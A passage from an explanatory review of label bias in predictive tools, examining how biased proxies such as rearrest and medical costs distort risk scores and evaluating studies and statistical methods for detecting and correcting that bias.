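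The running example helps explain why these results differ. If the record's only errors are missed reoffenders, and every reoffender in a group is equally likely to be missed, the true positive rate calculated from the record is correct. Constraining that rate therefore moves the model toward fairness on the intended outcome. In Wang, Liu and Levy's example, some negative cases also have positive labels, which distorts the rate. Equalized odds also uses the false positive rate, which missed offences distort even when nobody has a false record.

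### Does fairness reduce accuracy?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone and the information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai argue that rearrest is the wrong measure of a prediction's accuracy. A court wants to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, but COMPAS predicts any new arrest. If arrest data exaggerate Black people's risk, a model that matches those data less closely may be no worse at predicting crime. This is their reply to critics who argue that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes.

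This argument is sound within its limits. As the neighbourhood example showed, a model can be worse at predicting arrests and better at predicting behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite survey evidence that Black people are about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. By the earlier formula, Black users' recording rate would be about 2.9 times that of other users.

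Cofone and Khern-am-nuai began with 60,789 COMPAS records and used three methods for estimating cause and effect. They found that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list, such as age, sex, marital status and legal status, don't include the number of earlier arrests or convictions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in people's records.

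They next trained a standard model to predict COMPAS's own score, divided into high and low risk, and compared the racial disparity in its predictions with that in the data. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment, the ratio fell from 0.48 in the data to 0.38 in the predictions. They conclude that models like COMPAS amplify bias, but the result shows only that a model imitating COMPAS exaggerated the gap in COMPAS's scores, not that COMPAS exaggerated a gap in arrests.

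Finally, they trained a range of models with demographic parity as the constraint. In the model closest to parity, accuracy, again measured as agreement with COMPAS scores, fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. The researchers also compared the predictions with actual arrests, using ProPublica's follow-up data with Barenstein's correction. The table rearranges their results for 1,244 people.

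| | Standard model | Model closest to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled high risk | 218 of 621 (35%) | 14 of 621 (2%) |
| Other people labelled high risk | 82 of 623 (13%) | 9 of 623 (1%) |
| Black people with a new arrest labelled low risk | 107 of 262 (41%) | 250 of 262 (95%) |
| Other people with a new arrest labelled low risk | 124 of 179 (69%) | 171 of 179 (96%) |
| Black people without a new arrest labelled high risk | 63 of 359 (18%) | 2 of 359 (1%) |
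| Other people without a new arrest labelled high risk | 27 of 444 (6%) | 1 of 444 (0.2%) |

The model achieved parity by labelling almost everyone low risk. Its predictions matched the arrest data for 59% of Black people and 72% of others. Labelling everyone low risk would have matched them for 58% and 71%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a useful tool could achieve parity, for example by flagging a quarter of each group.

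McConvey and colleagues saw a similar result when they applied a fairness method to their replica of the Ontario college's tool. The method brought the true positive rates for men and women within five percentage points of each other, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who did not finish on time, the share predicted to finish rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

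Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's test of equalized odds supports their case better. The constrained model's predictions matched the arrest data for 74% of Black people and 78% of others, compared with 75% and 78% for the standard model. It labelled 27 Black people without a new arrest as high risk, down from 96, but it also labelled 133 Black people with a new arrest as low risk, up from 62.

But the error rates were still unequal when measured against arrests. Among people with no new arrest, the constrained model labelled 8% of Black people and 3% of others high risk. Among people with a new arrest, it missed 51% of Black people and 72% of others. The likely reason is that the constraint equalized errors in predicting COMPAS scores rather than arrests. This is another example of a model that meets a fairness test on one label but fails it on another.

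How much the extra missed arrests matter depends on why the arrest data are biased. If the main problem is that police fail to catch many White offenders, the Black people with a new arrest have still committed a crime, so labelling them low risk is a mistake. An accurate correction would then raise White people's scores, but the model closest to parity labelled fewer people high risk in both groups. The missed arrests matter less if many were wrongful or were for minor offences, such as drug possession, that a court would not consider a reason for detention.

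Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little, but argue that it does not reduce public safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in the arrest data. A court would need to know the size of that bias to apply this rule, and their study does not measure it. They note that the racial gap they found in COMPAS scores is similar to an 11% gap that other researchers found in pretrial detention, but neither figure is based on a comparison of arrests with crimes.

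Their preferred outcome, committing a violent crime, is closer to what a court wants to know, but no dataset records it directly, so it is open to the same objection as rearrest. They never test their models against it, and any test would need another proxy, such as arrests for violence or reports from victims. The earlier evidence also supports such a correction less for violent arrests than for drug arrests. A constraint that makes predictions of drug offending more accurate could therefore make predictions of violence less accurate.

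## How can the bias be detected when the intended outcome is not recorded?

Researchers can detect label bias if they have a second measure of the intended outcome that is not biased between groups. They check whether this measure differs between groups among people with the same score. Hospitals have good second measures of illness, such as blood tests, but courts have few for crime because most alternatives to rearrest also depend on an arrest.

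### A tool that predicted costs instead of illness

The clearest case is the commercial health tool mentioned earlier, which used medical costs to choose patients for an extra-care programme. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

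If equal scores mean equal need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, first on costs and then on illness.

The tool predicted costs well. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked the tool only against costs, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little sign of bias.

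To measure illness, the researchers linked the scores to health records and counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

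A tool can misjudge illness because it predicts its label badly or because the label is a poor measure of illness. Here the label was cost, and the tool predicted it about equally well for both groups, so the problem was the label. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients may reduce the care they receive.

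The researchers then simulated a programme without this bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the patients in each band who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have produced 26.9%.

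Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in their labels. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
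| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, while the models' performance on the other measures changed much less. The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and costs reduced this excess by 84%.

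The count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illness. If doctors overlook more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the measured one, so this flaw would not account for the finding.

### What a second measure must be like

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used causal diagrams of how a person's group can affect the second proxy to work out when this kind of comparison is valid. If the intended outcome causes the proxy, as illness leads to a diagnosis, the proxy is unbiased when group membership can affect it only through that outcome. Equally ill Black and White patients are then equally likely to get the diagnosis. In the earlier notation, *r* and *f* must be the same in both groups. The diagrams also assume that the features used for prediction affect the proxy only through the intended outcome.

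For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple result then follows from the formula for the recorded rate. Among people with the same score, *f* adds the same amount to both groups' rates and cancels out of the difference:

difference in second proxy = (*r* − *f*) × difference in intended outcome

If the second proxy differs between the groups, the intended outcome must differ too.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a crude proxy can hide a real one. If *r* is 25% and *f* is 20%, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 1 point, which is easy to miss in a small dataset. Mhasawade and colleagues simulated two unbiased proxies and also found a smaller gap with the noisier one. They conclude that a tool that looks fair on an unbiased proxy is fair on the intended outcome only under further assumptions about how informative the proxy is.

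Some proxies are causes of the intended outcome rather than effects. For example, students must earn credits before they can get a degree. Credits are an unbiased proxy if students with equal credits are equally likely to graduate, whatever their group. Under this assumption, if students with the same score earn the same credits in both groups, they also have the same chance of a degree. But a difference in credits does not always mean a difference in degrees, so inferring one from the other requires further assumptions.

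The researchers also reexamined the hospital case using the artificial public version of its data. They trained a model to predict costs without using race and found that White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. A developer who saw only the cost data might try to fix this by adding race as a predictor. Adding race equalized the two groups' costs at the 55th percentile, where the hospital began referring patients to their doctors, but it widened the racial gap in chronic conditions.

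The data alone could not show which measure to trust. Mhasawade and colleagues followed the original study in treating chronic conditions as an unbiased measure, a judgement based on knowledge of the health system. They acknowledge that their method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and that nobody yet knows whether biased proxies can be identified without one.

### Why reconviction cannot check rearrest

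Reconviction data miss the same uncaught offenders as rearrest data, because police usually have to arrest someone before a court can convict them. This limits reconviction's value as a second measure for a tool trained on rearrest, even though a court has examined the evidence.

In the earlier example, groups A and B have recording rates of 60% and 30% and no false records. Suppose courts convict half of the people arrested in each group, and a perfect model of rearrest gives some people in each group a score of 18%.

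| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rearrest | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of reconviction | 9% | 9% |
| True chance of reoffending | 30% | 60% |

The tool looks fair on both arrest and conviction records, although people in group B are twice as likely to reoffend as people in group A with the same score. The agreement between the records shows only that courts convicted the same share of arrested people in each group.

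Disagreement between proxies can also mislead an auditor. If courts convicted 50% of the people arrested in A but only 40% of those arrested in B, the reconviction rates would be 9% and 7.2%. An auditor who trusted convictions would conclude that the tool exaggerates B's risk relative to A's, when the opposite is true. Mhasawade and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation with two biased proxies. A model trained on the true outcome appeared unfair when judged against either proxy, so an auditor with only those proxies might have rejected it.

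A third measure can help if the measures' errors are independent among people with the same true outcome. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) draws on proofs that researchers can then work out the error rates of several imperfect measures without knowing anyone's true outcome. Two yes-or-no measures give five unknowns (the true rate, plus *r* and *f* for each measure) but only three independent frequencies. Three measures give seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. Arrest, conviction and imprisonment do not meet the independence condition, because each one usually requires the one before it.

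The best second measures come from a process separate from the one that produced the first. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues note in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) that sensor readings, unlike county reports of disaster damage, do not depend on how local staff collect data. In the ten-city study of speeding, phone data served as the second measure because phones recorded drivers' speed whether or not police were watching.

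Coston and colleagues describe an example from child welfare, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, as a proxy for harm to the child. Other researchers compared its scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. Welfare staff do not decide who goes to hospital, so this is better evidence than another welfare decision would be. However, a link across all children does not show that equal scores mean equal harm in every group, and some families may be less willing to take an injured child to hospital.

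### Testing whether a score predicts something else

A score can also predict something it should not. For example, St George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for this problem. Discriminant validity, a part of construct validity, means that a measure does not capture unintended concepts.

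The test has five steps:

1. Choose one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the intended outcome, and an impermissible proxy, which the tool should not be predicting. For law school admissions, grades could be permissible and race impermissible.
2. Use a separate set of cases to convert the tool's score into a probability of each outcome. This calibration step shows how much the score reveals about each one.
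3. For each person in the test data, calculate a loss for each outcome, which is larger the further the probability was from the truth. With log loss, a predicted probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 if the outcome occurs and 2.3 if it does not.
4. Rank each person's losses from lowest to highest, and find the average rank of the impermissible proxy.
5. Shuffle each person's losses among the outcomes at random, many times, and count how often the shuffled average rank is at least as high as the real one.

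The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the tool predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible ones. If the p-value, the share of shuffles that match the real average, is below 5%, Coston rejects this hypothesis and concludes that the tool has discriminant validity with respect to that proxy. If there is only one permissible proxy, the test uses the difference between each person's two losses instead of the ranks.

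Coston applied the test to data on US law students. A simple model used undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, which is required to practise law.

The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It failed for race, recorded as White or non-White, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students. The model scored a White student above a non-White student 89% of the time, but it scored a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time. A version trained to remove information about race lowered the 89% figure to 64% but also failed.

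Without the calibration step, both models would have passed the test for race. Their raw scores estimated the chance of above-median grades, which averaged about 50%, so they were poor estimates of the chance that a student was White. But the scores still contained information about race, and calibration made it detectable.

The 91% figure is less striking than it looks, because 93% of the students were White. After calibration, even a score with no predictive value would give every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would seem to predict race better than grades.

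Coston's results for family income point to the same problem. The model ranked students with high family incomes correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of students, which is about the share who did not have a high income. The 89% ranking figure for race does not depend on how many students are White, so it is stronger evidence that the law school scores reflect race than the test result is.

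### What the test can show about COMPAS

Coston also tested COMPAS, using rearrest within two years as the permissible proxy but stressing that rearrest is a poor measure of crime. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. A risk score may reasonably use age, but it should do more than identify young defendants.

COMPAS did not pass for age, with a p-value close to 1, and narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255. Because Coston ran two tests, she required the smaller p-value to be no more than 0.025. An appendix lists race as a pass, so the race result is best treated as borderline. People under 25 were a minority of the defendants, so the problem with uncommon outcomes may also have affected the result for age.

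Even if COMPAS had passed the test, it could still have had label bias. The test compares how well a score predicts arrest with how well it predicts race. A tool trained on arrests could predict arrest much better than race, even if police caught offenders in one group twice as often as in the other. Coston acknowledges that a tool can pass while predicting a poor proxy for crime. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail, so the result may not apply to everyone a court assesses.

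Failing the test also does not prove that a tool is invalid. The test limits the chance that an invalid tool will pass, but not the chance that a valid tool will fail, which can easily happen with a small sample. Suppose 100 valid and 100 invalid tools are tested, and 30 of the valid tools and 5 of the invalid ones pass. Of the 165 tools that fail, 70 are valid.

When a tool fails, Coston recommends testing it again on more data. If it still fails, developers should reconsider what they are trying to predict and which outcome they use. She warns against adjusting a model repeatedly until it passes, because one version will eventually pass by chance.

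### Checking the records themselves

The least demanding check is to trace how a record comes to exist, which takes only expert knowledge and staff time. Coston and colleagues propose a set of written questions for this, such as when an outcome becomes known and whether the institution's own decision affects it. One example is a child welfare hotline that uses a second report about a child as a proxy for harm. People may report children who are safe and fail to report children who are in danger. Families of colour and poor families are also more likely to be reported again, whatever the true risk to the child. A review like this can suggest which group the errors affect most, but it cannot measure how large the errors are.

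*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* offers measures intended to detect label bias from a dataset without outside information. The paper tests them by adding artificial errors to labels it treats as correct, including the arrest data for COMPAS. These tests do not show that the measures can detect bias already in those labels. Any such method needs an assumption about what unbiased data would look like, because recorded rates of 24% and 12% in two groups can come from equal or unequal offending.

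Some records contain clues about what they leave out. Vishnubhatla and colleagues cite a study of New York and Chicago that estimated how often residents report local problems, using only the logs of their requests to the city.

Measuring the intended outcome for a small sample gives stronger evidence. In the earlier graduation example, the university's six-year record listed 280 non-graduates in group A and 500 in group B, but 80 of those in A and 300 of those in B later earned a degree. Suppose the university traced 100 randomly chosen non-graduates from each group and found about the same proportions. From these 200 people, it could estimate that its recording rate was between 87% and 93% for A and between 59% and 66% for B, which would be enough to show that the record was biased.

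This works only if the sample represents everyone the university recorded as a non-graduate. Former students who earned a degree may be easier to find or more willing to reply. The paper *proxymate* (2026) warns that adjustments based on an unrepresentative sample can leave a bias in place or increase it.

Linking existing records can make it unnecessary to contact anyone. In the Virginia study, for example, researchers could use the national degree records to find how many students in each group had transferred and graduated but were counted as failures.

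For crime, researchers cannot obtain true outcomes even for a small sample. The nearest substitute is to interview people about their offending and link their answers to their arrest records. Researchers could then calculate what share of the people who admit to an offence were arrested for it, which they cannot do with national surveys and police incident reports. Such a study is expensive because researchers need people's consent and have to keep in touch with them for years.

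Linked interviews can reveal a difference in recording rates even if one group is less honest than the other, provided honesty does not depend on whether a person was arrested. In practice, people may be more willing to admit an offence that is already on record. Suppose 90% of reoffenders who were arrested admit to reoffending, but only 60% of those who were not arrested do. In the running example, the estimated recording rates would be 69% for A and 39% for B, instead of 60% and 30%. Both estimates are too high, but the researchers would still find that police catch reoffenders in A about 1.8 times as often as those in B.

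## Can a statistical correction recover the intended outcome?

A correction can recover the intended outcome if the analyst knows how often the record is wrong in each group. Methods range from one line of arithmetic to elaborate models, but they all require those error rates or an assumption about them.

### The simplest correction

Rearranging the earlier formula for the recorded rate gives an estimate of the true rate:

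true rate = (recorded rate − false-record rate) ÷ (1 − false-record rate − missed rate)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same correction can adjust a recorded outcome rate for false records and missed outcomes. The missed rate is the share of people with the intended outcome who have no record, or 1 − *r*. In the running example nobody has a false record, so the correction divides each group's recorded rate by *r*. The missed rates are 40% in A and 70% in B, so the corrected rates are 24% ÷ 60% = 40% for A and 12% ÷ 30% = 40% for B, and the false difference disappears.

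If the analyst wrongly believes that B's recording rate is 40%, the correction gives 30% for B, and B appears to reoffend less than A. If the analyst believes it is 20%, the correction gives 60%. The arrest data fit all three answers equally well.

Mistakes about false records matter most when the outcome is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for posts that break a platform's rules. Suppose 1% of people have an outcome, the recording rate is 90% and 2% of everyone else has a false record. The recorded rate is then 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. An analyst who ignored false records and divided by 90% would get 3.2%, even further from the true rate.

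The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 people in group B, the recorded rate of 12% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Dividing by the 30% recording rate increases the margin to about 7 points, even if the analyst knows that 30% exactly.

Developers can apply the same formula to individual scores. A person in B with a score of 22.5% would get a corrected score of 75%, which is right if police are equally likely to catch every reoffender in B. Suppose instead that they catch 35% of reoffenders in the higher-risk half of the group and 15% in the lower-risk half. The recording rate for the whole group is still 30%, but the two halves now score 21% and 3%. Dividing by 30% still gives the correct group average of 40%, but it gives the two halves corrected scores of 70% and 10%, when their true risks are 60% and 20%.

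Such a correction treats two people with identical records differently because they belong to different groups. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using race in this way may violate US law against disparate treatment, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

### Correcting the training procedure

Developers can adjust the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training reduces, instead of adjusting finished scores. Wang and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that depends on the recorded label and the rates of label errors in the person's group. On average, the new loss equals the loss that the true labels would give.

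In group B, each person with a record counts as 3⅓ reoffenders and as minus 2⅓ non-reoffenders. The 120 people with a record therefore count as 400 reoffenders and minus 280 non-reoffenders. Each of the 880 people without a record counts as one non-reoffender, so the group has 400 reoffenders and 600 non-reoffenders in total, which matches the true numbers. The procedure keeps the reoffenders whom police missed from lowering the predictions, although it doesn't identify them.

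Wang and colleagues' other method, group peer loss, needs only the difference *r* − *f* for each group. It takes the loss for each case and subtracts the loss from pairing one random person's features with another's label, so always predicting the most common label doesn't reduce the loss. The method is exact only if half of each group has the outcome. Otherwise, developers have to tune it.

Both methods also adjust the fairness constraint, but their formula looks wrong. It assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the tool flags true reoffenders no more often than anyone else. No useful tool would meet that condition. The fair tool described earlier flags 75% of the uncaught reoffenders in B and 25% of the people who did not reoffend. Its true positive rate is 75%, but the formula gives 51%.

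An auditor who knows B's recording rate can calculate the correct false positive rate more simply, provided that police are as likely to catch a flagged reoffender as an unflagged one. The tool flagged 90 people in B who have a record. Since only 30% of reoffenders are recorded, it flagged 90 ÷ 30% = 300 reoffenders. The other 150 of the 450 people it flagged did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 25%.

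Wang and colleagues tested their methods on five datasets by flipping between 10% and 55% of the training labels, depending on the group and the original label, while leaving the test labels unchanged. The table shows their results for COMPAS arrest data with four groups defined by race and sex. The gap is the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates.

| Training method, with a fairness constraint | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
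|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 66.0% | 5.9 points |
| Flipped labels, no correction | 53.7% | 12.9 points |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss, known error rates | 65.7% | 0.9 points |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss, estimated error rates | 58.8% | 2.5 points |

The correction recovered almost all of the lost accuracy when the error rates were known, but less than half when they were estimated. It also failed on a set of 1,000 German credit records, where the gap grew from 2.7 to 11.8 points even with known rates. The experiments applied the corrected loss and the doubtful constraint together, so they do not show how much harm the constraint does.

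These tests all treat the original arrest labels as the truth, so they show that the method can undo errors the researchers added, but not whether it can undo errors made by the police. Wang and colleagues caution that correcting labels that were already accurate could increase inequality.

### Assuming that the true labels are fair

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) avoid the need for error rates by assuming that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness rule. If the rule is demographic parity, for example, they assume that the outcome is equally common in every group. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows, which might be the case if the person assigning the labels was prejudiced but trying to be accurate.

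Under these assumptions, developers can correct the bias by giving some training cases more weight than others:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels with equal weights.
2. Measure how far its predictions depart from the fairness rule.
3. If the model predicts the outcome too rarely for a group, give more weight to that group's positive cases and less to its negative ones. If it predicts the outcome too often, do the reverse.
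4. Retrain the model, and repeat until the predictions satisfy the rule.

This leaves every label unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard changing labels as training on falsified data.

In the running example, a model whose only feature is group membership would predict a rate of about 17% for both groups. This removes the false difference, but the estimate is still far below the true rate of 40%. If the true rates were instead 40% and 20%, and police caught 60% of reoffenders in each group, the method would give the same predictions and erase a real difference. The recorded rates are 24% and 12% in both cases, so the predictions depend on the choice of fairness rule.

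*Recovering from Biased Data* proposes reweighting as a simpler alternative to requiring equal true positive rates. The mislabeled group's recorded positives get more weight, until they make up the same share of their group as positives do in the other group. Each recorded positive in group B would count about 2.3 times. Under the paper's assumptions, reweighting also recovers the best model, but requiring demographic parity does not.

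Jiang and Nachum's strongest test used images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of 20% of the training images to "2", then trained a model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the correct share. Accuracy on the true labels rose from 88.2% to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. But this test supplied the true rate, which a court or college would not know. Their tests on five fairness datasets, including COMPAS, measured accuracy against the recorded labels. On COMPAS, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 31% to 35%, but because the error was measured against those labels, we cannot tell whether predictions of actual reoffending became better or worse.

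### Combining several imperfect measures

A latent variable is not observed directly but affects several things that people can measure. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) treat health as a latent variable in the public version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues used. Their model uses eight measures, including costs, chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood test results. It estimates how strongly each one reflects a patient's underlying health, and predicts that health from the previous year's data.

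The model's central assumption is that the measures' errors are independent, so among equally healthy patients, knowing a patient's costs does not help predict their blood pressure. The model also assumes linear relationships. To keep race from affecting the final score, the researchers include it when they fit the model but make predictions as if all patients were the same race.

After this adjustment to a model that predicted costs alone, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. With the latent measure of health, most of that gap disappeared. The model also estimated that White patients' costs were 22% higher than those of equally healthy Black patients.

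This evidence is limited because the researchers judged the scores by chronic conditions, one of the eight measures in the model, and had no independent record of true health. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since one measure, total costs, includes another, avoidable costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues used the number of chronic conditions as their trustworthy measure of health, but the model by Boeschoten and colleagues estimates that this number differs between Black and White patients in equal health. The direction of the difference is unclear because the paper's text and its table caption contradict each other about which group a positive number refers to. Either the number of chronic conditions is a biased measure or the model's estimate of health is wrong. If most of the model's eight measures understated illness in Black patients, for example, its estimate would too.

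### Stating what is known about the errors

A Bayesian model combines data with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. Mikhaeil and colleagues use such models to represent the intended outcome, the process that records it and the analyst's uncertainty about both. If the analyst is unsure how often police catch offenders, the predictions reflect that uncertainty.

They tested the approach on the simulation of policing, behaviour and arrests described earlier, in which adding neighbourhood policing to a model could make it worse at predicting behaviour. Their model predicted behaviour more accurately than either the simple or the fuller regression, and about as well as a model trained on behaviour itself. Its errors were unrelated to the level of policing.

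However, much of the answer came from the priors. Arrest data can show how strongly policing is associated with arrests, but cannot separate the effect of police attention from a real difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore supplied narrow priors for β, the relationship between policing and behaviour, and γ, the effect of behaviour on arrests. They centred both on the true values and assumed they knew how much behaviour varied.

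If the true β is zero, a correct model with the values used earlier would subtract about 0.08 from the predicted behaviour for each unit of policing. An analyst who fitted the same data but assumed that β was 0.2 would instead add about 0.12. This correction would raise the scores of people in heavily policed areas when it should lower them.

Mikhaeil and colleagues tested wrong values of both numbers. Either could reduce accuracy, but avoiding systematic errors between neighbourhoods required the correct β. They accept that nobody can measure true crime well enough to settle β, and conclude that predictions of crime from arrests are "always skewed by our prior assumptions about crime." They still see an advantage in their method over ordinary regression, which also relies on an assumption about the errors but doesn't let the analyst vary it.

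Their diabetes example is more convincing because blood sugar readings provided a direct check. The researchers trained the model only on diagnoses. They assumed that nobody had a false diagnosis and that uninsured people needed more severe symptoms than insured people to get a diagnosis, and they set the size of that difference using published estimates of undiagnosed diabetes. Ordinary regressions underestimated the risk of diabetes, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The corrected predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood sugar readings, for both insured and uninsured people.

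### When decisions affect the errors

The methods described so far assume that the institution's decisions do not change the error rates. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) show in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* that this assumption fails in the hospital data. They compared costs with a measure of medical need, treating high costs as a sign of high need.

| | Patients without high need whom costs wrongly identified as high need | Patients with high need whom costs missed |
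|---|---|---|
| All patients | 37% | 38% |
| Patients enrolled in the extra-care programme | 64% | 13% |

One likely reason is that enrolled patients saw doctors more often, so their care cost more even if they were no sicker. Court data would have a similar problem if officers caught a larger share of the offences committed by people under close supervision. A correction that assumed the same recording rate for everyone would then overstate the risk of supervised people relative to others.

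Guerdan and colleagues' method predicts what would happen to a person under a particular decision, such as release without supervision. It corrects for label error, the effect of the decision and the fact that officials do not choose people at random:

1. Estimate the false-record and missed rates separately for people who received each decision.
2. Estimate each person's chance of receiving the decision from their recorded features.
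3. Take only the people who received the decision, and give more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. The weighted group then resembles the whole population.
4. Train a model on this group with a corrected loss of the kind that Wang and colleagues use.

The weights work only if everyone had some chance of each decision and the data contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Bail data often do not meet the second condition, because judges see and hear things that are not recorded. The method also assumes error rates are the same for everyone who received a given decision, although Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining it with corrections for differences between groups.

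In simulations with 60,000 cases, a model trained directly on the true outcomes was about 77% accurate. The new method achieved 73% to 75% when it used the correct error rates, but only 65% to 69% when it estimated them. A model that corrected for neither label error nor the effect of decisions achieved 47% to 56%. Correcting for only one of the two problems was also unreliable. For example, a model that corrected for the effect of decisions but not for label error achieved 51% to 75%, depending on the kind of error.

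The researchers also used data from two randomised trials, one of health insurance in Oregon and one of job retraining. They kept the real features and outcomes but flipped some of the labels. When given the correct error rates, the method estimated the programmes' effects about as well as a model trained on the original labels. When the rates were estimated, its performance depended heavily on the assumptions behind the estimates.

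### Writing the bias as a program

*ProbLog4Fairness* lets developers describe a suspected bias using ProbLog, a programming language in which logical rules can have probabilities. For example, a developer might write that a lender approves all applicants who can repay, except for 10% of those from poor neighbourhoods, whom it rejects because of bias.

During training, a neural network predicts the fair label, and the program converts this into a prediction of the biased label. The training procedure compares that prediction with the recorded label and adjusts the network. After training, developers can remove the program and use the network's predictions of the fair label. This approach can represent several sources of bias at once.

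The researchers tested their method on the student dataset with both exam results and people's biased predictions. They trained the network on the biased predictions and evaluated it against the exam results, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted passes that were correct with the share of actual passes the model found. The network scored higher than the other fairness methods tested, and the difference between its predictions for boys and girls was close to the true difference. It did not match a model trained on the exam results.

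Simpler programs scored higher than the full one. One of them assumed that nobody had predicted a pass for a student who failed. That was not strictly true, but too few students had failed to estimate reliably how often this happened, and a slightly wrong assumption can do less harm than an unreliable estimate.

The method had an important advantage in this test because the researchers calculated the bias rates from the exam results. A college with only the biased labels could not calculate those rates.

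A further test used photographs of celebrities. Human annotators had often mislabeled whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and other researchers had since corrected the labels. The mistakes were related to smiling, high cheekbones and image blur. A statistical correction for all three factors worked better than a correction for any one of them. In criminal justice, a correction for race alone could likewise miss errors that vary with location or type of offence.

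### Where the error rates come from

Developers cannot determine the error rates of recorded labels from the labels alone, so they need another source of data. The most direct source is a validation sample, in which researchers measure the true outcome for some of the people in the record. According to *ProbLog4Fairness*, a sample of 184 people from a group who truly have the outcome is enough to estimate how often the record misses them to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In the paper's simulation with a true bias rate of 30%, estimation errors of this size did little harm.

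Larger samples are necessary when the record misses most cases. If the recording rate in group B is 30%, an estimate accurate to within 10 points could fall between 20% and 40%, which would put the corrected reoffending rate between 30% and 60%. Halving the margin to 5 points would require a sample of about 740 reoffenders and would narrow the corrected range to between 34% and 48%.

The sample must also be representative. One made up mostly of frequent offenders, for example, would exaggerate the recording rate.

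Several independent measures can replace a validation sample, as in the latent-variable model, but arrests, convictions and prison sentences are not independent. The remaining option is to assume something about the true outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues call such an assumption an anchor and describe three kinds:

- Some people are certain not to have the outcome. Their chance of a record is then the false-record rate.
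- Some people are certain to have the outcome. Their chance of a record is then the recording rate.
- The analyst knows the true rate for the whole population from another study.

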